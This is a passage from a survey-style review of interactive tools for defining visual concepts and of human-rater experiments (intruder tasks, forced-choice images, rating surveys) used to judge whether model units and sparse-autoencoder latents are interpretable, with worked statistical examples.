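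Modeling Collaborator's tie with the users on hard concepts depends on "hand pointing", where it scored 0.81 and the user's labels scored 0.50. Without that concept, its average falls to 0.56 and the users' average rises to 0.61. On "healthy dish", it scored 0.53, better than the crowd but worse than the user. It may therefore be a good substitute for the user when the difficulty is seeing what a picture shows, and a weaker one when the difficulty is knowing what the user means.

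Both systems assume that the user's concept stays the same. Agile Modeling does show users difficult photos, but it picks those its classifier labels with low confidence, and these may be clear to a person.

### A definition that changes during the session

The third system, *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025), revises the definition itself. Wang, Stretcu and colleagues first analysed 20 definitions from professional content moderators, who have to define subjective concepts as part of their job, and ran sessions with five moderators. Sketching a definition was usually easy, but finding images to test it was slow and frustrating. For instance, someone might define "beautiful images" to include city parks and exclude factories, and not notice the gap in the definition until they saw a picture of an industrial site converted into a park.

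In Agile Deliberation, the classifier is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that also accepts images, and the written definition is its prompt. Editing the definition therefore changes the classifier immediately, without training.

A session starts with scoping. If the concept has several parts, the system first splits it into at most three. It then proposes sub-concepts with example photos, and the user chooses whether to include each one in the definition, exclude it, or do neither. After this stage, one definition of "healthy food" included healthy dishes and healthy drinks such as smoothies. It excluded processed food, raw ingredients, and pictures in which food is not the main subject, such as photos of people shopping for groceries.

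The system then uses a language model to write search queries for cases that the definition leaves unclear, such as sweet fruit juice or salads with heavy mayonnaise dressings. Each query returns 50 to 100 photos. The system removes near-duplicates and clusters the remaining photos by shared visual characteristics.

To choose a cluster, the paper proposes a bandit rule. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines, who has to balance playing the best machine so far against trying the others. In round t, the rule picks the cluster m with the highest value of

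μ̂(m) + β √(log t / n(m))

Here μ̂(m) is the average reward from the cluster so far, for example the share of classifier errors the user corrected, and n(m) is the number of times the user has seen the cluster. The constant β sets how much extra weight goes to clusters the user has rarely seen. Suppose β is 0.5 and five rounds have passed. Creamy salads came up four times with an average reward of 0.6, and fruit juices came up once with a reward of 0.4. In round six, the salads score 0.6 + 0.33 = 0.93 and the juices score 0.4 + 0.67 = 1.07, so the rule picks the juices.

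The appendix gives a simpler formula for the system that participants used:

score = 0.5 × mistake rate + 0.3 × feedback rate + 0.15 × exploration value + 0.05 × diversity

The mistake rate is the share of a cluster's viewed photos that the classifier got wrong, according to the user, and the feedback rate is the share the user commented on. The exploration value is higher for clusters with many unseen photos, and diversity measures how much the user's ratings vary within the cluster. The user study provides little evidence about how well the bandit rule would work.

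The photos in a cluster can still be unclear for different reasons, so the system samples 25 of them, has a model write a sentence about what makes each one unclear, and looks for at least five with similar sentences. The user then considers a single question, such as how much creamy sauce a healthy dish can have. For each photo, the user reads the classifier's prediction and reasons, marks the photo as in or out of the concept, and can add a comment, for example that a light drizzle of cream would be fine.

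A language model turns this feedback into five revised definitions. The system keeps the three that work best on the current photos, and from these it selects the one with the highest F1 on all the labels the user has given so far:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the user has labelled ten photos, four of them as healthy. One definition accepts six photos, including all four healthy ones, so its precision is 0.67, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.80. A stricter definition accepts only three photos, all of them healthy, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.86. The system picks the stricter definition because its F1 is higher, and the user can edit the wording before the next round.

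This check is useful because people often make a prompt worse when they revise it. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), 20 people wrote and revised prompts for labelling data without correct answers to compare against. After four revisions, accuracy had risen for nine, fallen for ten and stayed the same for one.

But F1 on all past labels rewards outdated definitions if the user has changed their mind. Suppose a user accepts five smoothies in the first round and decides in the fourth that sugary drinks don't count. Definitions that include smoothies still score better on those five labels. The published procedure adds new labels but has no step for correcting old ones. A possible remedy, from *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026), is to find the examples that a change of definition affects, relabel them automatically where the new rule is clear,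 and ask a person about a selection of the others.

### How well Agile Deliberation worked

Wang and colleagues recruited nine people from their own organisation who had never worked as content moderators. Each took part in two 90-minute sessions. In one session they used Agile Deliberation, and in the other they searched for borderline images and rewrote the prompt themselves. They spent about 45 minutes on the definition and then labelled 200 new photos as a test. The concepts were "healthy food" and "paid to play", which covers clickbait images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment.

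The table gives the average F1 for each group. "Zero-shot" means the classifier had only the initial description, and "automatic" means Modeling Collaborator expanded the description without the user's help.

| Concept and session | Zero-shot | Automatic | User's final definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play, manual | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
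| Healthy food, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food, manual | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The paper reports that its method improved F1 by an average of 0.105 over zero-shot and 0.075 over the automatic method, which it writes as 10.5% and 7.5%. The reported advantage of "more than 3%" over manual work compares each group's change from its own zero-shot score. For "paid to play", the group using the paper's method gained 11 points and the manual group gained 8. For "healthy food", the first group gained 10 points while the manual group lost 3, but the manual group started at 0.82 and had much less room to improve.

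Agile Deliberation's small lead on "paid to play" did not carry over to two Qwen models, where its finished definitions gained 6 and 10 points over zero-shot and the manual ones gained 15 and 12. For "healthy food", Agile Deliberation stayed ahead on both models. With only nine people per system, differences of this size could easily be chance. Some of the original lead may also have come from wording that suited Gemini, since the system had selected its definitions by testing them on that model.

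Participants found Agile Deliberation easier than manual work. On the survey, their average ratings for effort were 3.11 and 4.67 respectively, and all nine preferred Agile Deliberation. They rated the ease of writing a comprehensive definition almost the same, at 4.11 and 4.00. The study did not test the borderline photos and the automatic rewriting separately, so either could be responsible for most of the benefit.

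### Selecting image patches and accepting features

The Google systems produce classifiers but do not show whether another model uses the concept. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents ConceptExtract, a tool for studying an existing model. It cuts images into patches, runs them through the model and records their activations at one layer. It then displays patches with similar activations close together and can highlight those where the model made mistakes.

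In one example, a user examining a road-scene model notices that it sometimes misses obstacles in the shade of a tree. The user picks some image patches with shadows and some without, and a small network learns to distinguish them using the model's activations. The user then corrects the network's most confident mistakes and trains it again. The finished "shadow" extractor finds more patches with shadows, so the user can check whether the model does worse on them. The tool also computes TCAV scores for the concept. Training the road model on images with artificial shadows raised its score for obstacles, measured by the overlap between predicted and true outlines, from 50.6% to 53.1%.

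A poor extractor may be a sign that the model doesn't represent the concept well. For "bobby cars", a kind of toy car, about 40% of the top fifty patches were correct when the extractor used the road model's activations, compared with about 70% when it used those of VGG-16, a general image classifier. The road model had learned only to separate obstacles, road and background, a task that hardly requires distinguishing toy cars from other obstacles.

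The user can also decide which features belong to a concept, instead of labelling whole examples. *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) presents such a method for medical records, where labelling a single patient can mean reading a long file. A concept is a list of features, and it applies to a patient whose record contains at least one of them. For "anxiety", the user might start the list with the diagnosis "generalized anxiety". The system then suggests additions, and the user accepts or rejects each one. A doctor would probably accept lorazepam, a drug for anxiety, and reject "other insomnia", even if insomnia helped to predict the patient's treatment.

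To choose a suggestion, the system estimates how much each unused feature would improve the model's predictions and keeps the top 5%. From these it picks the feature the user seems most likely to accept, judging by how often it occurs in the same records as features the user has already accepted or rejected. People can inspect the finished list, whereas a CAV or a ConceptExtract network can pick up an accidental property of the examples without anyone noticing.

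In tests with ten suggestions per concept, the lists matched the intended concepts on 71% of restaurants in a set of Yelp reviews and 78% of psychiatric patients. A method that asked for labels on whole examples reached 61% and 60%. But the user was a program that accepted every feature on a list the researchers had made by hand. This favours a method that learns lists, and it leaves out the fact that real people may hesitate or change their minds. Lage and Doshi-Velez leave open how accurately real people can accept and reject features. They also point out that a link that seems intuitive to a user may still make the list a worse match for what the user means.

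### When the user also supplies the test labels

In all three Google studies, the user who decides what the concept means also labels the test data. This is hard to avoid, because nobody else can say which photos fit that person's idea of "healthy food". But the session may also change the user's idea. A high F1 could therefore mean that the session improved the definition or that the user's idea shifted to match it.

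Stretcu and colleagues drew their test photos from data that the system never used for training. They took equal numbers from each range of classifier scores so that the test would include both easy and hard cases. They acknowledge that this sampling can bias the results, for example by giving too much weight to photos from score ranges that contain few of them. Separate test photos prevent a classifier from scoring well by memorising its training examples, but they can't show whether labelling 600 photos changed the user's standards.

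The other studies mostly avoided the problem by testing against concepts that were already fixed. Toubal and colleagues reused the test labels from Agile Modeling, so their system's suggestions could not have influenced the labels. Zhao and colleagues used the road dataset's existing annotations, but these covered objects such as dogs and toy cars, which people hardly disagree about. They also interviewed one expert, who had watched a demonstration of the tool. Lage and Doshi-Velez tested without real users, so the problem did not arise.

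Agile Deliberation is the most exposed to this problem, because its purpose is to make users reconsider. Wang and colleagues had each participant define a given concept with only one of the two systems, because they expected the first session to fix the person's view. They did not ask participants to label any photos before the session, although those labels would have shown how much the session changed each person's view.

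For "healthy food", participants in the Agile Deliberation group labelled as healthy 33% of the photos that the zero-shot classifier accepted, compared with 73% in the manual group. The classifier missed few healthy photos in either group, so the manual group must have called roughly twice as many photos healthy, assuming that the classifier accepted much the same photos each time. The groups were small, so stricter people may have ended up in the Agile Deliberation group by chance. But 45 minutes of borderline cases may also have made people stricter, which would have lowered the zero-shot score and made the gain from the session look larger. "Paid to play" shows no such gap, which is some evidence against the session having made people stricter.

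There is good evidence that a language model's suggestions can influence how people label text. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people assign themes to quotes from community conversations, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. People who saw suggestions often adopted them, and this significantly changed the distribution of labels. The model scored significantly higher when the researchers evaluated it against those labels. Suggestions also made people more confident in their answers, so a user's confidence is weak evidence that a definition is their own.

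Explanations may have a similar effect. In *Prompting in the Dark*, people who saw a model's explanations gave more similar labels. Agile Deliberation shows such explanations before the user labels each borderline photo, which could make users' definitions more similar than their original ideas were. A user's first label can also affect later ones. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (2024) found that people anchored on their label for one sentence when labelling variations of it.

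Agreement with a system's proposals is harder to interpret. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a study of a tool that proposes scoring criteria, participants overwhelmingly agreed with them and rarely deleted any. The criteria may have been good, or people may have found it easier to accept a reasonable list than to think of what was missing. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises a similar doubt about people who change their criteria. They may have really changed their minds, or they may just be reacting to the particular outputs they saw.

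Some influence on users is welcome, since people use these systems to discover distinctions they hadn't thought of. A user who sees a creamy salad and decides that dressing matters may be glad to have noticed. To find out how much the system shapes a user's concept, researchers could randomly assign users to start from one of two definitions of "healthy food", one that includes smoothies and one that excludes them. If the two groups still disagreed about smoothies a month later, when labelling new photos without the system, the starting definition would have shaped what they meant by the term.

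## Forced-choice experiments on whether people grasp what a unit responds to

A rater's grasp of what a unit responds to can be checked against the model's activations, unlike what counts as "healthy food", which is up to the user. Suppose a rater looks at nine films that strongly activate a latent, then chooses which of two new films also activates it strongly. A rater who has grasped what the nine films have in common should usually choose correctly, while one who hasn't can only guess and will be right about half the time. The latent's score is the raters' accuracy, judged by how far it exceeds chance.

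In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) score latents without written descriptions so that a clumsy description cannot lower the score. They call a latent interpretable if a person can intuitively understand it and so tell the texts that activate it from those that don't. Raters never have to put the pattern into words, which helps because someone may recognise a certain kind of deadpan joke at once and still be unable to define it.

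### Finding the word that does not belong

The intruder task comes from research on topic models, programs that look for recurring themes in a collection of unlabeled documents. Each topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. Researchers used to judge these models mainly by how well they predicted unseen documents, and assumed that people could make sense of the topics. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested that assumption in *Reading Tea Leaves*.

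They took a topic's five most probable words and added an intruder, a word with a low probability in that topic but a high probability in another. The high probability elsewhere kept raters from rejecting the intruder just because it was rare. Eight online workers then saw the six words in random order and picked the one that didn't belong. For "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people quickly choose "apple". For "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", they have nothing to go on and tend to guess. The topic's score is

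model precision = (raters who chose the intruder) / (all raters)

and guessing gives 1/6, or about 17%.

A low score can reflect a flaw in the topic rather than confusion among raters. The top five words of one topic from the *New York Times* were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight raters chose "taxis" as the intruder, so at most one found the real intruder, but the seven had correctly noticed a word that didn't belong in the topic.

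Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on about 8,400 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The correlated topic model, which learns which topics tend to occur together, was generally the best at predicting unseen documents, but its topics scored worst with the raters. Predictive accuracy was therefore a poor guide to whether people could understand a model. The researchers point out that if a model finds many related topics, the intruder may come from a topic close to the one under test, which makes it harder to spot. This could explain some of the correlated model's low score.

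Raters also need to know the material. In early trials, people needed too much encyclopedic knowledge to do well, so the researchers removed all proper nouns. For a similar reason, Balog and colleagues asked workers only about films they had seen.

A companion task tested whether a model's topics fitted its documents. Workers read an article's title and first few sentences, then tried to pick which of four topics the model had not assigned to it. They did well on specific subjects such as the Lindy Hop dance, and badly on the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

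*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) describes word intrusion as a behavioural test of coherence, unlike asking people to rate topics directly. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) applied word intrusion to 18 topic models, with four topic words and one intruder, and added a task that mixes words from the most easily confused pairs of topics.

### Choosing between two images

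*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used forced choice to test how much people learn from feature visualisations, which are synthetic pictures meant to show what a unit inside an image model responds to. A program makes each picture by starting with random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the unit's activation.

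The units were channels of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. In each trial, one side of the screen showed nine reference images that strongly activated a channel, and the other side showed nine that activated it very weakly. In the middle were two ordinary photographs, one that activated the channel strongly and one that activated it very weakly. The participant chose the photograph that seemed to belong with the strongly activating references, clicking one of three buttons to show their confidence, and then learned whether the choice was right. Lay participants were told only that a computer program had "favorite images" and that they had to find another one.

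In the first experiment, ten people worked through 45 channels under three conditions. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with the photographs that activated the channel most, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with these photographs than with the synthetic references. Without any references, accuracy was close to 50%, so people could tell little from the photographs in the middle alone and must have learned something from the references.

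Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the participants also had to choose between photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test because people mainly want to understand how a model behaves on natural images. That is a reasonable basis for choosing a method, but synthetic images might still convey something about a unit that choices between photographs can't reveal.

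A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, varied how many reference images participants saw. With one strongly activating reference, they were right on 73% of trials when it was a photograph and about 65% when it was synthetic. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating references, accuracy rose to 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. A unit's score therefore depends partly on how the unit is presented. The ten participants who were familiar with such networks did no better than the 13 lay people, which suggested that larger studies could use online workers.

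The researchers made the task as easy as they could to get an upper bound on how much the references help. They admit they were still often surprised that people chose the right image and could not explain those choices. Accuracy can show that people picked up some pattern without showing which one.

### Larger vision models are no easier to understand

Three years later, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same task to compare nine image models. There was reason to expect scale to make units easier to understand, because a larger model has more units, so each might respond to fewer unrelated concepts, and because models trained on more images tend to make decisions more like people's.

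The nine models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. In some pairs, the models had the same architecture, but one was trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and the other on 400 million images from the web. The researchers randomly chose 84 units per model for each comparison, since testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would have cost about $25,000. They tested 767 units across all the experiments.

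More than 1,900 online workers took part. Each had to pass at least five practice trials, then did 40 real trials mixed with five that had an obvious answer. The researchers discarded data from workers who missed more than one obvious answer, rushed, took far too long or nearly always clicked in the same position. Of more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed all the checks, with 30 for each unit. The results therefore describe attentive workers.

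With photographs as references, participants chose correctly around 80% of the time for every model. No model was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the oldest one tested, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers were slightly harder. Most differences between models were not statistically significant. The number of training images made no practical difference, nor did the similarity between a model's decisions and people's.

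The comparison covered a narrow range of model sizes by current standards, since the largest model had only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. The GoogLeNet units came only from the last layers of its main blocks, following earlier studies, while those of most other models came from a wider mix of layers. The study also assumes that single units are the right thing to test. If larger models spread each concept over many units, people could find the units confusing even if those models contained more understandable directions.

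Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did in all seven models for which the researchers tested both. The researchers left vision transformers out of this comparison because they found no sound way to make synthetic images for them. Training a model to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input made its synthetic images more helpful, but photographs were still much better.

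Better synthetic images may narrow the gap. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for making images whose balance of coarse and fine detail is close to that of real photographs. Fel and colleagues tested it on 174 people with a harder task, choosing between two copies of one photograph with different parts covered. Seeing the new images as references roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer compared with seeing no references. Images from the older method, which Borowski and colleagues had tested, gave no significant benefit. But Fel and colleagues did not test photographs as references, and they tested only output units, which stand for whole classes such as "peacock" or "broccoli".

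The most sobering result in the 2023 study is that people did much worse when the two photographs in the middle were less extreme. The easy version uses the images in ImageNet that activate a unit most and least. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two models with less extreme images and the same references. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, where an image still activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do, and with synthetic references it dropped almost to chance. With photographs as references, accuracy kept falling at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units that people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they still understood in the harder versions.

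The researchers considered whether the harder task was fair. If a unit's activations had formed two separate peaks, the moderately strong images might have reflected a different kind of behaviour from the strongest. They found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, and concluded that the task was fair. But a single peak is weak evidence of a single concept, because the shape of the distribution doesn't show what is in the images. Whether or not the harder task is fair, a score of 80% on the easy version mostly measures what people understand about a tiny fraction of a unit's inputs.

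### Four texts and an intruder

Paulo and Belrose adapted word intrusion to language models. They trained sparse autoencoders on four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, and tested 56 of the latents.

For each latent, they sorted the texts that activated it by activation strength and divided them into ten equal groups, or deciles. Each prompt contained four texts from the same decile and an intruder that activated other latents but not this one. Every text was 32 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). In the four activating texts, markers showed the tokens on which the latent was active. In the intruder, markers surrounded about the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The rater had to find the intruder, so random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

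Human accuracy averaged 65% and reached 78% in the highest deciles. It was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven. As in the image experiments, weakly activating examples were harder, but accuracy fell less steeply with text. It was up to 20% higher in the top decile than in the bottom one, where it was still clearly above chance. For the best latents, accuracy stayed above 75% even in the bottom decile.

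The gentler decline doesn't prove that latents are easier to understand than channels in image models, because the tasks differ. Zimmermann and colleagues always used the most extreme images as references and made only the test images weaker, so people had to apply a pattern from strong examples to weaker ones. In the intruder task, all four activating texts come from the same decile, so a rater could find a different pattern in each decile and still do well.

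The raters were the authors, who knew how such latents usually behave and had good reason to concentrate, so other people might score lower. Borowski and colleagues found no advantage for experts, but they tested pictures, where a lay person can match shapes and colours. Each rater also saw the same latent 10 to 20 times and could learn from earlier prompts. To limit this, Paulo and Belrose shuffled the latents and did not show the raters which decile the texts came from.

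Different tasks have different chance levels, so their accuracies are not directly comparable. A rough correction assumes that a rater either knows the answer or guesses blindly. If the rater knows a share k of the answers and the chance level is c, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)c, so k = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

| Task | Chance | Accuracy | Share known (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two images, photographs as references (Borowski and colleagues) | 50% | 92% | 84% |
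| Two images, synthetic references (Borowski and colleagues) | 50% | 82% | 64% |
| Two images, photographs as references (Zimmermann and colleagues) | 50% | about 80% | about 60% |
| Four texts and an intruder (Paulo and Belrose) | 20% | 65% | 56% |

By this measure, the 65% for texts is close to the 80% for images, although it looks much worse. The correction is crude because people can often rule out some options without knowing the answer.

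Paulo and Belrose also gave the task to language models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did 50 prompts for each latent, and the rank correlation between its scores and the human scores was 0.85. People mostly scored higher than the model, which suggests that the model was not relying on patterns too convoluted for people to see. The next table gives ordinary correlations with human accuracy and adds three other automatic scores. In detection, a model reads a description of the latent and predicts whether a text activates it. In fuzzing, the model predicts whether the marked tokens in a text activate it. Example embedding uses a small network to check whether texts that activate the latent resemble one another, and needs no description.

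| Automatic score | Correlation with human intruder accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intruder task, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 |
| Intruder task, Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 |
| Intruder task, QwQ 32b | 0.78 |
| Intruder task, Llama 3.1 70b | 0.77 |
| Intruder task, Llama 3.1 8b | 0.64 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Example embedding | 0.48 |

The models that did the same task as the people agreed with them most, except for the smallest Llama, which found only 27% of the intruders. The weaker correlations for detection and fuzzing are consistent with the argument for leaving out descriptions, but those scores also come from different tasks.

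For a concept such as "funny", it matters whether a latent's activation tracks how funny something is or only whether it is funny at all. Paulo and Belrose tested this with sets of five texts that all activate the latent, where the intruder comes from a different activation decile than the other four. If activation measured degree, texts from distant deciles should be easy to tell apart, whether the intruder is the weaker or the stronger one. Llama 3.1 70b, the only judge in this version, found a weak text among four of the strongest 51% of the time. With a strong text among four weak ones, it never did better than chance and sometimes fell to about 13%. Perhaps the strong text looked like the clearest example of the pattern, so Llama picked a weak one instead. The researchers saw no clear evidence of latents that measure degree, but nobody has reported how people do on this version.

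### How much chance affects a unit's score

With so few prompts per latent, luck has a large effect. Suppose a rater finds 13 intruders out of 20, which is 65%. The standard error is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 20) ≈ 0.107

and a rough 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 44% to 86%. Paulo and Belrose sort latents into bands 20 points wide, from low to very high interpretability. This latent would land in the 60–80% band, but it could easily belong in the one above or below.

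Rankings of single units are therefore unreliable. If another latent scores 17 out of 20, the difference is 20 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 26. A rater would need about 350 prompts to measure one latent to within five percentage points.

Luck alone would produce a wide range of scores. If all 56 latents had a true accuracy of 65% and each were tested on 20 prompts, the best would typically score near 90% and the worst near 40%. The actual scores were more spread out, with one in seven below 30%, so the latents do differ in accuracy. But the highest-scoring latents would probably score lower on new prompts.

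The image study has 30 responses per unit, which gives a confidence interval of about 66% to 94% for a unit that scores 80%. Even this interval is somewhat too narrow, because the 30 responses came from ten sets of images, with three people answering each set, and a confusing set will probably mislead all three.

Averages over many units are much more reliable. In a pilot for the 2023 study, unit scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, so the average of 84 units has a margin of error of about three points. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of ten points between models, the smallest they considered important in practice. The finding that scale doesn't help is therefore fairly secure within the range they tested, but there is usually not enough data to be confident that one channel is clearer than another.

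Sampling error also limits how strongly two sets of scores can correlate. If the latents' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 25 points, then with about 15 prompts per latent for the person and 50 for the model, even perfect agreement on the true accuracies would give a correlation of only about 0.90. Claude's 0.85 is close to that limit.

The same reasoning casts doubt on another of Paulo and Belrose's results. The two human raters' scores correlated at 0.87 across 40 latents, with only three to five prompts per latent. If the raters had seen different prompts, a correlation of about 0.6 would have been more likely. They may have seen the same prompts, in which case the result shows that two people find the same prompts easy, and is weaker evidence about whether a latent would get the same score with new prompts.

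### Right answers without much understanding

An intruder that is too easy to spot will raise the score. Suppose a latent responds to slapstick. A rater who has noticed only that the other films are comedies will pick out a war film as the intruder, but would have to notice the slapstick to pick out a dry political satire. Both versions have the same chance level and would look like the same task in a table of results.

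Fel and colleagues ran into this problem in a pilot with 42 people. In one of the two photographs, a patch covered the part that most affected the unit's activation. In the other, the patch was placed to keep the activation as high as possible, so it often covered only background. People who saw no references were right 83% of the time, presumably because they chose the photograph where the main object was still visible. For the main study, the researchers moved the second patch onto another object or another part of the same object.

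In an earlier experiment of this kind, described in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people understand which part of an image drives a unit, rather than only which images go with it. Participants scored 60% without references and 66–67% with them, whether the references were photographs, synthetic images or a mixture. Always picking the photograph with the main object uncovered would have scored 63%. Compared with chance, a score of 67% suggests that people knew about a third of the answers. Compared with 60%, it suggests that the references prevented only about 18% of the mistakes people made without them.

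A condition without references is therefore an essential control. The intruder task needs a different control, because the activating texts are themselves the evidence. In Paulo and Belrose's version, the markers in the intruder surround random tokens, while a latent is sometimes active on several neighbouring tokens. A rater might spot the intruder by its scattered markers, without understanding the latent. To check this, researchers could instead mark the tokens in the intruder that activate some other latent. If accuracy stayed the same, raters had not been relying on the scattered markers.

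People can also succeed by noticing a surface feature. If four texts all have a marker around the word "taxi", anyone can find the intruder, even if the latent responds only to taxis in complaints about fares. Klindt and colleagues had a program pick whichever image looked most like one of the references, and its choices matched people's fairly well for units in early layers. Visual similarity may be all there is to understand about a unit that detects a texture, but matching surface features wouldn't show that people understand a unit that supposedly represents "funny".

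A unit that responds to more than one concept can also score well. If a neuron responds to cars and to cats, its nine reference images will probably include some of each, so a participant can correctly match a new photograph of a cat to the cats. High accuracy shows that people can recognise the unit's strongest inputs, but not that those inputs all belong to one concept.

Finally, recognising what activates a unit doesn't show how the unit affects the model's output. This limits every task described here, including the one with covered photographs, which tests what in the input causes the activation. Paulo and Belrose criticise activation-based scores of descriptions as entirely correlational, and the objection also applies to their own intruder task. Researchers can test effects on the output by altering a latent and checking whether a description predicts the change, but this requires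 a written description again. A forced-choice version could instead show raters the films that activate the latent most strongly and two lists of recommendations, and ask which list the model produced with that latent turned up.

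## Ratings and labels on whether a description fits

Forced-choice tasks test whether people recognise the inputs that activate a unit. But users of interpretability tools often see only a description, such as "bicycle helmet", and need to know whether it is right. Researchers commonly check this with a survey that asks raters how well the description matches the unit's top-activating examples, often on a scale from 1 to 5. These surveys are easy to run, but small differences in the question change what the answers mean.

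### What the surveys ask

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether people could find any meaning in a unit's images, so they showed no descriptions. They put sparse autoencoders inside image classifiers designed so that the contributions of single pixels add up exactly to a latent's activation. This let them highlight the parts of a photo that activated the latent.

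Thirty-eight volunteers looked at figures showing the ten images that most activated a unit and rated each figure's interpretability from 1 to 5. The units were 200 randomly chosen latents and, as a baseline, 60 channels from the original classifiers. Half of each group came from an early layer and half from a late one. In both layers, the volunteers found the latents far more interpretable than the channels.

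The baseline matters because no answer on such a scale can be wrong. A volunteer who sees patterns everywhere can give every unit a 5, so the latents' average rating means little by itself. The difference between the average ratings for latents and channels is more informative because the same people rated both.

To test the highlighting, the researchers made two versions of each latent's figure and divided the volunteers into ten groups. Every group saw some latents with highlighting and others without. Highlighting raised the ratings, mostly for early layers, where the increase was about half a point. This may be because an early latent can respond to a small curve anywhere in the photo. The rating of one latent that responded to upward-facing curves rose by 2.5 points.

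The average is more trustworthy than that example. The 38 people were in ten groups, so probably only about four saw each version of a figure. If people's ratings of the same figure have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the largest difference in 100 comparisons between two groups of four would be about two points by chance. The researchers' chart of the effect also covers only latents that averaged 2.5 or less without highlighting. Some of these must have had unusually strict raters, and would have scored higher with new raters even without highlighting.

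A high rating doesn't show which concept the rater had in mind. Two people might both give a 5 to the same ten photos, one thinking of helmets and the other of cyclists. To find out, researchers would have to ask people to name the concept and then compare the names.

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, did show names, and asked about the images and the name separately. They trained an SAE on CLIP, the model that turns pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers. Each latent has a dictionary vector p, the list of numbers it adds to the rebuilt activations when it is active. The researchers compared p with CLIP's list T(v) for every word v among the 20,000 most common English words, and gave the latent the word with the highest cosine similarity:

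name = argmax over v of cos(p, T(v))

The cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. (The published formula asks for the lowest similarity, but the text describes the rule correctly.)

The survey covered latents whose names had a high, intermediate or low similarity to the dictionary vector. Raters looked at each latent's top-activating images and judged whether these shared a concept that a person could understand. If so, they judged how accurate the name was. As a baseline, the raters also judged CLIP's own neurons, which an older tool, CLIP-Dissect, had named.

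The latents' images were much more coherent than the neurons'. Latents whose vectors were less similar to their names also had less coherent images, so a latent that matches every word in the vocabulary poorly may have no clear meaning. But some latents with coherent images had bad names.

With only one survey question, the researchers would have missed this last group or mistaken a bad name for a bad latent. They suspected that the bad names came partly from the vocabulary, which contained only single words. For example, two latents were named "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When the researchers added the longer terms to the vocabulary, each latent got the right one. When they instead removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities that each have a prominent bridge of the matching kind. Raters would presumably give "prague"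 a low rating as a name for pictures of arch bridges, even though the word list caused the problem.

### Images that the raters never see

Both surveys relied on top-activating examples, which show whether a unit's strongest activations match its description. Because raters never saw matching inputs that failed to activate the unit, the surveys cannot establish whether every input that matches the description activates it.

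Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photos, 100 of which show a dog. A unit is about equally active on all the dog photos and inactive on the rest. Ten of the dog photos show poodles, and the unit happens to be slightly more active on these, so anyone who looks at the top ten photos will see only poodles. The table compares three descriptions of the unit, treating it as either on or off.

| Description | Photos that fit it | Top ten photos that fit it | Correlation with the unit |
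|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 10 | 10 | 0.30 |
| Dog | 100 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 400 | 10 | 0.41 |

"Poodle", "dog" and "animal" all fit every photo that the raters see. "Poodle" would probably get the best ratings because it is the most specific, but it misses 90 of the 100 photos that activate the unit. "Animal" covers all 100, but it also covers 300 photos that don't activate the unit. Raters would need to see the full set of photos to tell that "dog" is right.

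A unit may also respond more weakly to an unrelated concept. One neuron in ResNet-50, an image classifier, responds to both trains and invertebrates. If most of the top ten images showed one of the two, raters could approve a description that omitted the other.

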